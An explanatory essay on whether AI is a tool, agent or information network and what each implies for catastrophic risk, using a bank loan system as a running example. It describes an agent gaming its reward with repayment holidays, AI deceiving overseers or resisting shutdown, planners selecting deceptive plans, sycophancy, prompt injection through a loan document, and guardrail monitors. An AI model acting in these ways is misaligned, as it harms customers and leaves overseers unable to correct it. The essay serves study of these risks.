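# AI as a tool, an agent or an information network, and what each view implies for catastrophic risk

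## What does it mean to call an AI system a tool, an agent or an information network?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things which normally take human intelligence, such as translating a letter or judging whether a borrower will repay. Much of the present debate concerns large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a statistical model that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI systems could become, and the disagreement often begins with what kind of thing an AI system is. Some call it a tool, like a spreadsheet. Others call it an agent, more like an employee or an adversary. Others see it as an information network, comparable to print, markets or bureaucracies, which connect and process the information of whole societies.

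Calling an AI system a tool, an agent or an information network is a claim about what kind of thing it is, and people use these framings to decide which facts and risks matter. A tool, in this debate, is a system whose output a person considers and then uses or discards. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. An information network consists of people, documents and machines that exchange information and can therefore act together, as a church, a state or a bank does. "Tool" and "agent" describe how one system relates to the people around it, while "information network" describes a whole arrangement. People who take the network view mean that an AI system is part of such an arrangement, or that it does for human writing roughly what a market does for goods.

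*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. This definition is based on behaviour. Researchers have proposed formal tests for the harder question of whether anything inside the system counts as a goal.

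In the first stage of training, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a model processes an enormous body of human text and estimates how probable long sequences of words are, which allows it to predict the next word and so to write. A later stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the system's behaviour according to a score for its results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two common sources of the score: people who rate the answers, and automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Developers can then add "scaffolding", extra software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. With scaffolding, a model that used to answer questions can also make bookings, buy things and send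 messages, so the same model can be part of a tool or an agent.

### One loan system, described three ways

A bank might buy an AI system to help with loan applications from small businesses. A baker asks for £30,000 to replace her oven. The system reads her accounts and covering letter, estimates the chance that she will repay, say 81%, and gives a paragraph of reasons. A loan officer reads the estimate and the reasons, rings the baker if something looks odd, and decides whether to lend.

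Anyone who describes this system as a tool will ask whether the score is right and what people do with it. Scores can be wrong for mundane reasons. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction program from the company Epic that looked accurate when the company validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the program was partly relying on physicians' own judgment that a patient had sepsis. The bank's model could fail in the same way if its training files recorded a step that officers take only after they have made up their minds, such as ordering a valuation of the premises. That failure would be an accident, whereas misuse requires a person with bad intent, such as a manager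 who uses the scores to shut out a neighbourhood or a fraudster who submits applications from a hundred invented bakeries with flawless invented accounts.

The tool description also depends on the officer considering the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny "automation bias". An officer who clears forty files an hour by approving everything over 75% still signs each loan, but it is hard to say that she decides it, so the same software has more or less stopped being a tool.

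Now suppose that the bank connects the model to its email, the credit register and the payment system, and instructs it to process applications by itself. The system writes to the baker for a missing tax return, checks the register, approves the loan and transfers the money before any employee has opened the file. Officers review a sample of files each month. A bad score now loses the bank £30,000 straight away, whereas before it wasted a few minutes of an officer's time. An applicant could also hide instructions in a document telling the system to approve the loan, a trick known as prompt injection, and so make it pay out.

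The agent description also raises the worry of misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it, even though no user means harm. Suppose the bank's engineers want sound lending and train the system with reinforcement learning, scoring it by the share of its loans with no missed payment in the first twelve months. Offering shaky borrowers a year without repayments raises that score, so training can teach the system to do so without any attack or broken component. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from accidents because a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people meant.

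The problem can arise even when the score is well chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin. The concern is that a more capable system might give its overseers false information, or resist shutdown, in order to continue with something they would have stopped. The bank's monthly inspection is weak protection against this, because the officers are reading files that the system wrote.

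The network description includes the people and institutions around the software. Here the score is a coarse-graining of the baker, a simplified summary that drops most of the detail so that people can act on it. Institutions relied on such summaries long before computers. Farrell and colleagues give prices, election results and the categories of state bureaucracies as examples, and they class markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, or systematic ways of organising relations among people. Someone who takes this view looks at how the score affects everyone who handles it. Accountants learn which phrases raise the score and put them in every letter, until the letters carry no information. Officers who no longer visit bakeries forget how to judge one. The regulator used to read officers' notes and now receives a monthly average. If ten banks license the same model, they may all make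 the same mistake in the same month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of such correlated failures among agents that share an underlying model, though it adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

None of this requires an AI system with goals, or even a score that was wrong when it was produced. The 2008 financial crisis is a precedent that didn't involve AI. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the crisis were building up.

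If the imaginary bank's loans began to default in large numbers, three investigators could each write a different but true report. One who saw the system as a tool would check the validation records and count how often officers overruled the score. One who saw it as an agent would read its logs and discover the year without repayments. One who saw it as part of an information network would ask why ten banks and their regulator all noticed so late, and would find that nobody was still looking at bakeries. A bank or government that sent only one of them would miss what the other two found.

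### What AI is, what it will become, and how to treat it

Calling AI a tool, an agent or an information network can describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future or prescribe how people should treat it, and arguments about AI go wrong when people confuse these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis that AI is "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, makes all three. They combine the prediction and the prescription when they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

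The claims need different evidence. An auditor can determine in an afternoon whether the bank's system is a tool today by checking who approves payments and how long they take to do it. Whether it will still be a tool in five years depends on wages, competitors and how reliable the models become. Whether the bank ought to keep the officer depends on what it owes its customers and how much risk it should run, which an auditor can't determine from the logs.

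The answers can also differ from one another. A person who thinks that AI systems are fast becoming agents may conclude that companies should be made to keep them as tools, because otherwise they will not remain tools. Farrell and his co-authors deny that large models are intelligent agents or that more data and computing power will turn them into agents, but they see no reason in principle why some future artificial system could not be one. Their description therefore gives little reassurance about the long run, and they do not present it as reassuring.

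Descriptions also go out of date faster than the rest. Farrell and colleagues published theirs in March 2025. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus reported that deployment of AI agents had risen sharply during 2025 and had continued to rise in 2026. One can still hold that the model inside an agent is a summary of human culture, since scaffolding does not change what the model learned from. But it has become much harder to treat agents as a hypothetical topic to address later.

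### Combining the framings

The definitions allow more than one framing to be used at once. The historian Yuval Noah Harari combines two in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He describes states, churches, armies and corporations as information networks, and says of AI that "it is not a tool. It's an agent." He worries about AI agents operating inside these networks, and one of his examples is AIs in banks that decide who gets a loan.

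Farrell and colleagues start from much the same comparison with bureaucracies but use it to reject the agent view. They argue that people have always turned large social technologies into characters because such technologies are hard to think about. We talk about what "the market" wants, and they think we are prone to make the same mistake with a chatbot. Both sides would see the loan system as a piece of bureaucracy, but for Harari it is a new official, while for Farrell and colleagues it is closer to a new kind of form, one that condenses the judgements of thousands of earlier officers and applicants. The difference matters because only an official can have aims of its own, though a form can still do a great deal of damage if everyone has to fill it in.

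### From a bad loan to a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. One bank's bad loans fall far short of that, but the three descriptions also apply to a system that runs an electricity grid, selects military targets or is used by every bank at once.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions that run on them. Many official definitions are narrower and already assume a particular framing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. This definition treats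 AI as an agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that sufficient disruption alone can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar possibility, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that human control erodes, but its chapter on loss of control covers the active kind.

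The agent route has the most developed literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions of it. In one, Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. In another, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors point to misaligned systems that come to preserve themselves because survival helps achieve almost any goal.

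Someone can hold one of these framings without expecting the catastrophe associated with it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. They worry more about people and organisations using AI for their own ends, with results such as inequality and democratic backsliding, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. Farrell and colleagues write about cultural homogenisation and concentrated ownership, and do not forecast a collapse. The last column of the table gives the route to catastrophe that each framing makes easiest to see.

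| Framing | Who holds it | Route to catastrophe it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse and accident: people turn powerful systems to harmful ends, or rely on faulty ones |
| Agent | Cotra; Bengio and co-authors; Harari, who places the agents inside networks | Misaligned agents: systems pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction |
| Information network | Farrell and colleagues, who reject the agent view; Harari, who combines the two | Erosion or capture of institutions: people lose the knowledge or the power to correct the systems they live under |

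## Is an AI that only gives advice safer than one that acts?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The institute expected such an AI to be an agent and wanted to work out in advance how to give it safe goals, a project it called Friendly AI. In the passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected an easier option, which was to build even very capable AI as a tool that works out what to do, shows the answer and stops.

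His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal of getting her to take its route, so it has no reason to trick her.

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action, A, would give the highest value of some measure P, using a fixed set of data D. Then they diverge:

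- A tool displays A, together with the outcomes A would probably cause along the way and other actions that also score well.
- An agent carries out A.

The two versions of the bank's loan system differ in this way. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from the tool version, because it isn't instructed to bring about a high value of P. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no motive to hide the mistake.

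Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculation from execution, because most software already did so. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. A programmer who can find those steps in the code can leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky allowed for exceptions, such as a simulated human brain whose inner workings nobody understands, but he pointed out that the institute would have no way to install its safe goals in most such machines either.

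The same observation about software led him to expect that general AI would arrive as a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered for the institute that most software acts without consulting anyone, and that people notice the programs that do consult them and forget the rest. For example, a computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

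Each of them was partly right. Chatbots did arrive mostly as systems that answer questions, and developers can leave out the execution step by not adding scaffolding. Companies have since added scaffolding on a large scale, partly because of competitive pressure. But people could also inspect the calculation in Karnofsky's tool, which had a stated measure P and a score for every option. A language model normally offers neither. When it recommends a loan, the reasons it gives are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

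### Faults in the machine

Yudkowsky's central objection is that it is hard to display an AI's answer in a way people can evaluate. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more capable planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but people would be unable to verify for themselves that the protein folds as the planner predicts. Chemists could at least make the protein and test it before any patient took it, whereas a plan for reorganising an economy couldn't be tested this way before it was carried out.

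Yudkowsky expected the designers to require that plans be understandable after they had taken a dozen answers on faith. The program would then have to choose its words by predicting what readers will believe or do. He used a commenter's example to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and in despair he kills himself. The reply meets the request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost, and its prediction was accurate.

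Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed procedure could explain the program's plans. The program would print its plan and answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" by looking up its own probabilities, without scoring answers by how the reader reacts. If the plan looked destructive, people would adjust the program and run it again. Once a plan looked safe, they would carry it out by other means, and they would automate more only after many successful rounds. He wanted this trial and error to replace the institute's attempt to settle the theory first.

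He had used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as his example, and Yudkowsky answered that nobody could write the explaining procedure for it. AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining a vast number of programs, and its users don't know what anything inside those programs refers to. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of. To report the effect on patients, the procedure would first have to identify what represents patients in each program.

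A fixed printing procedure can't manipulate anyone, since nothing selects its wording for its effect, but people may be unable to read what it prints. Developers can make explanations readable by training on readers' reactions, but this rewards flattering explanations as well as clear ones. Today's chatbots are of this readable kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts their sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a current example of misalignment, and notes that it can harm vulnerable people by endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans. Flattery is far less serious than plotting a patient's death, but it confirms that advice alone can do harm when training rewards the adviser for the listener's response.

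Yudkowsky's patient came to harm through the wording of an answer, but a plan can also be dangerous in itself, even if a person reads it and carries it out. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one; sovereigns, which pursue broad goals on their own; and tools, which their designers intend to have no goals. He warned that even in a tool, a powerful search for plans can produce a harmful one without any intent to harm.

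The reason is that a search returns whatever scores well on P, and P always leaves something out. A planner asked to raise the bank's first-year score could suggest a year without repayments, which is what the badly trained agent offered. A loan officer might find the idea generous and adopt it. The designers can't foresee all such plans, because no program can examine every option. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took some thirty years to prove that 20 moves are sometimes necessary and then to find a method that never needs more, and they still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. So the plan a search returns depends partly on which plans are easy for it to find.

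In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong went further and argued that the search could favour deceptive plans. Suppose people ask a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve this, but people reading the plan would see only ordinary-looking steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and would depend on the summary to know where the steps led. If the program rated summaries by whether people would later agree that they were good, a plan to lobotomise everyone under the title "cure all humans" would score very highly. The designers could not fix this by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans behind them did.

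Armstrong also imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would notice after the second death and stop, so the plan would fail. A planner that predicted this would discard the plan. The remaining plans would be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Commenters under the post pointed out that this argument holds only if the planner scores each plan by what will happen after people have read it. Their gullibility then affects the score, which favours seductive plans. Google Maps instead scores a route as if the driver will follow it to the end. A planner that worked this way would give the murderous plan a high score and list it openly, and its readers would reject it. Armstrong concluded that a tool AI would be slightly safer than a free agent, but not by much. That seems right for a planner that models its readers and too harsh for one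 that doesn't, though even the second kind can return a plan so long that nobody spots the harm in it.

### Faults in the users

A tool can also become unsafe because of the people around it, even if its explanations are perfect. One of Karnofsky's readers illustrated this with a few lines of imaginary code. The program is asked for peace on Earth and displays its best plan as "press Enter for achieving peace". A person presses the key, and two years later only crickets are left. The program did what a tool should do, since it left the decision to a person.

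Loan officers who approve everything over 75% are an everyday example of this, and automation bias is a reason to expect more of them. Karnofsky's own proposal makes it easier to stop checking, because he suggested that people could drop particular steps of human review, such as review of which data the system may collect, once those steps were clearly working as intended. This is sensible where mistakes are frequent and minor, because people soon notice a bad step, but it works poorly for rare disasters. If one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, a reviewer who has read 2,000 plans has about an 82% chance of never having seen a bad one. She can't tell from her clean record whether the planner is safe, yet that record can seem like a good reason to move her to other work.

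Users can also turn a tool into an agent on purpose, by adding the missing instruction to carry out its advice. Karnofsky accepted that somebody might do this to gain power ahead of rivals. He thought security against such people was the solution, since a programmer who ignored ordinary caution would be unlikely to install the institute's safe goals. This argument has some force as a reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that a safe tool gives no protection against an agent that someone else builds from it.

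### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposes a more restricted adviser called Scientist AI. A user gives it a context X and a statement Y, and it estimates the probability that Y is true given X, rather than looking for the best action. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the design's development, uses the sample statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a sample answer of 0.05.

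Bengio and his co-authors think that an AI system needs three things to threaten human control: intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI is supposed to be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and its only affordance is to report probabilities.

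The design has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that would explain the data, and an "inference machine", which is a neural network, answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory T receives a weight according to its length and how well it predicts the data:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data given T)

The weights are scaled to add up to one, and the answer to a question is then a weighted average:

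P(Y given X) = sum over all T of [weight of T × P(Y given X and T)]

Suppose two theories of the same length fit the evidence about a new drug equally well. One gives an 80% chance that the drug is harmful and the other gives 2%. An ordinary neural network may settle on either theory and confidently report 2%. The average is 41%, high enough that most people would stop and investigate. No computer can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine only approximates the average. Its proponents argue that more computing power brings its estimate closer to the correct figure but makes a misaligned agent more dangerous.

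The length term is also meant to discourage hidden goals. Adding ten bits of secret instructions to a theory cuts its starting weight by a factor of 1,024, and elaborate scheming would take far more than ten bits. The authors say this threat needs more research.

Scientist AI's training differs from a chatbot's in two ways. First, developers sort the text into facts and claims before training. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and mathematical proofs go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. If a newspaper prints that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035, the system has to estimate whether that is true. Second, Scientist AI has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, whereas a chatbot learns to continue text as people would and can pick up their aims and evasions.

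Developers also score the system differently. They compare its probabilities with a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happens after someone reads an answer. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and is trying to predict the team's World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system whose score never depends on later events has no such incentive. As a further safeguard, users can ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the answer. In that world, the patient can't despair at a forecast that he will die, so the forecast can't contribute to his death.

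Bengio and colleagues answer Yudkowsky and Armstrong more fully than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky removed the instruction to execute and trusted that nothing in the calculation would lead the system to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent manipulation by controlling what training rewards, and they avoid much of the trouble with searching for plans because their system doesn't do it. They admit that the trouble can return if someone asks the system for plans. Selecting plans with a high probability of success may work much like maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the selected plan may exploit a loophole in them.

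Limiting an AI to advice doesn't reduce the risk from its users. A program that repeatedly asked Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, and carried out each answer, would be an agent. The 2025 paper describes this possibility and says that technical measures alone can't prevent it, so laws and treaties are needed too.

### Scientist AI as a check on agents

Since other people will build agents regardless, Bengio and his co-authors also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The guardrail identifies the plausible meanings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. If a rule prohibited concealing losses and the bank's agent proposed a year without repayments, one plausible meaning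 of "concealing" that made the offer a breach could be enough for the guardrail to block it. The guardrail would not have to determine which meaning is correct.

The same check applies to Scientist AI's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before showing this figure, the system estimates the chance that showing it would lead to harm, say 30%. It compares that with the chance of the same harm if it shows nothing, and declines to answer.

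So far there is a design and a proof, but no sign of a working Scientist AI. LawZero's research page mentions no trained version and lists only one experiment, which used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The result bears on whether a model could detect that it is in training, which would help it deceive its trainers, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

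In a proof that appeared in the summer of 2026, Bengio and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause serious harm more often than a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. They argue that such a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and training never rewards it, so it could happen only by accident.

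The proof covers little beyond hidden goals inside the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system. It also defines safety relative to the best prediction the available data allow, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. If nobody has recorded the warning signs of a new kind of financial collapse, a guardrail with no hidden goals will still approve the loans that cause one.

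Several of the assumptions are also untested. Much of the argument depends on separating facts from claims, but the 2026 paper gives only the requirements for a sorting procedure, not a finished algorithm. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had so far used its methods for weighing theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. LawZero's announcement of the proof, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results.

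The main criticism concerns the guardrail. Bengio and his co-authors say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent could find a way around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone who had such a system would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that an agent can do things a predictor can't, such as running a laboratory overnight. Bengio and colleagues had already suggested doing that work without an untrusted agent, by turning a Scientist AI into an agent and keeping its guardrails on. Ordinary code that people could read and audit would then choose the actions, using probabilities supplied by the predictor. LawZero says it is now working on such agents.

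## Why have AI tools been turned into agents?

LawZero began with a predictor that has no goals and now works on agents as well. Commercial developers made a similar move with their chatbots, and the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that having a person approve every step slows a system down, so buyers will prefer systems that don't need approval. He also thinks that a system becomes better at answering questions when it can choose its own actions, so even people who only want advice would prefer agents.

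### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern bases his economic argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for working out how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, output grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If a part takes 10% of the time, making it instantaneous raises output by about 11%. (Gwern puts the limit at 10%, which is the saving in time.) If a person's review takes half the time and the machine's work takes the other half, p is 0.5, and improving the machine can at most double output.

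Suppose the bank's system takes ten minutes to prepare a loan file, and then waits while an officer spends ten minutes reviewing it.

| Machine's time per file | Files an hour with review | Files an hour without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 6 | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 5.5 | 60 | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 5.9 | 600 | 101 times |

A bank that keeps its officer soon stops benefiting from a faster AI, but every improvement in the AI increases what the bank would gain by replacing her. Gwern concludes that firms may replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

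Gwern's clearest case is high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a firm's trades, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's trading speed. Profitable firms therefore keep few people in the process. He thinks this helps explain the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital, since people had little chance to understand the fault and step in before the money was gone.

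In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human partner eventually made play worse as well as slower. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computer and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's role shrank to preparing the computer's opening moves.

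The calculation assumes that the bank has only one officer and that she and the machine take turns. The bank could hire nine more officers, and the machine could prepare the next file while an officer reads the current one. Each baker would still wait ten minutes for an officer to read her file, but that hardly matters if she needs the oven next month. A trading firm can't solve its problem this way, because ten supervisors can't approve a single order any faster than one can.

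So where delay is harmless, the pressure to drop the review comes mostly from the officer's wages, which are sometimes worth paying. If ten minutes of her time costs £5, her review pays for itself by preventing one £30,000 loss in every 6,000 files, and a bank might reasonably keep her for that. It would be less likely to keep her if automation bias had led her to approve everything over 75%, because it would then be paying £5 a file for a review that prevented no losses.

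### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is that agents will give better answers. A neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, produces an answer through many small choices, and he argues that a system that learns to make them well will beat one whose designers fixed them in advance. The network can learn which parts of a sentence or image to focus on, how long to compute before it answers, and when to consult a database. It can also help choose its own training examples, which is useful because a network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another dog.

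The gains from choosing examples can be very large. Gwern cites a theoretical result for a simple problem in which the number of examples needed to bring the error below ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). For example, an engineer might know that a glue fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees and want to find that temperature to within a degree. She would need something like a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if she always tested the middle of the remaining range, since each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024.

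The Go-playing program AlphaGo is his example of a system that gained from acting in an environment. It first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. Then it played against itself and learned from winning and losing, which made it better than any human. Self-play also exposed it to positions missing from the human records. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because no competent human plays those strategies, so the programs have never seen the right reply.

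Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset:

best score among agents ≥ best score among tools

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks.

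The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a developer gets whatever limited training produces. An agent that hasn't yet learned when to leave the payment system alone is worse than a tool without access to it. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. He also accepts that someone could follow the proof and still believe the two are equally intelligent, because "at least as good" allows a tie. "Good" here means only a high score, and even the agent that offered borrowers a year without repayments had an excellent one.

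Gwern's argument is also weak because most of his examples of "action" take place inside the machine, such as concentrating on part of an image or picking the next photograph to study. A system could do all of these things and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense if it then showed its estimate to a loan officer, who made the decision. Evidence that internal choices improve an estimate doesn't show that the power to transfer £30,000 would improve it.

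Some outside actions do improve a system's answers, because searching the web, running a calculation or asking the baker for a missing tax return gives it information that a fixed file lacks. But a developer can allow these actions without giving the system access to payments, which would keep much of the gain in intelligence with far less risk. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems that look things up and try things out, but a weaker reason to expect systems that spend money or fire missiles. The case for expecting those has to rest mainly on the economic argument.

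Large language models also got further without acting than the essay would suggest. Gwern describes a tool as stuck with its best guess from a fixed set of data, yet an LLM acquires most of its knowledge from text it had no part in choosing. GPT-3, an early LLM that learned by prediction alone, could imitate agents well because agents wrote the text it learned from. This later led Gwern to take more seriously the idea that a tool could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The ability to imitate agents also made tools much easier to turn into agents on purpose.

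### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that he expected AI eventually to perform every task better than people. But he denied that this required a single all-purpose agent, the kind of system many researchers meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his model, "comprehensive AI services", many systems each perform a bounded task with bounded resources, and together they can do everything a general agent could.

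His standard example is a translator, which takes in a text, produces another text and stops. Extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry may improve its translations, but it doesn't need a plan for the future of the world. Developing a new service is itself a service, so the collection of services can keep growing without any program having to rewrite itself.

Drexler also describes how services could design a machine together. One component talks to the client about what she wants, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results, and further systems screen the best-scoring designs before anyone builds them. Developers train each component for its own job and treat computing time spent on anything else as waste. They can test the components separately and have rival systems look for faults in a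 proposal. Drexler argues that none of this is possible when a single opaque agent performs the same functions.

Some of these services, such as the system that drives a car, are agents by any ordinary definition. Drexler claims that an agent with open-ended goals adds nothing valuable to what a collection of agents and tools with limited jobs can provide.

Drexler also addresses the concern that human involvement creates a bottleneck. He distinguishes participation, in which a person acts inside a process and may delay it, from guidance, in which she sets its objectives and judges the results, and monitoring, in which she watches for trouble and can intervene. Guidance and monitoring need not delay the process. Drexler applies this distinction to basic research on AI techniques and says that systems with direct effects on the world will often need more human involvement.

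Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward speed, so he expects people to hand over control there. A government that revises its nuclear strategy over years gains little from deciding a few hours sooner. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and Drexler expects senior people to keep choosing among them.

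Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought Drexler's plan faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of his examples was his own essay. As he wrote it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Even when people can divide a task, their divisions tend to work less well than the structures a system learns for itself. Many services would also need the same abilities, so it would be cheaper to build one system that has them all. Something would also have to coordinate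 the services. Assigning work across a large project requires broad knowledge and long-term planning, so the coordinator could well be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to do without.

Ngo didn't believe that the people at the top would keep their jobs either. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, her company has no reason to employ her, and its AI systems may merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

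Drexler had already conceded that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it. His model is best read as an argument that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without a general agent, which could be true even if they build one anyway.

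Developments since 2019 support Ngo's view of how AI systems work internally and Drexler's view of how people use them. A single LLM now translates, summarises, writes programs and answers medical questions, whereas Drexler expected a separate specialised system for each task. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells both AI services and agents. Most customers give an agent a finite task, such as repairing a program or compiling a report, though nothing about the underlying model confines it to that task.

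### The record to late 2026

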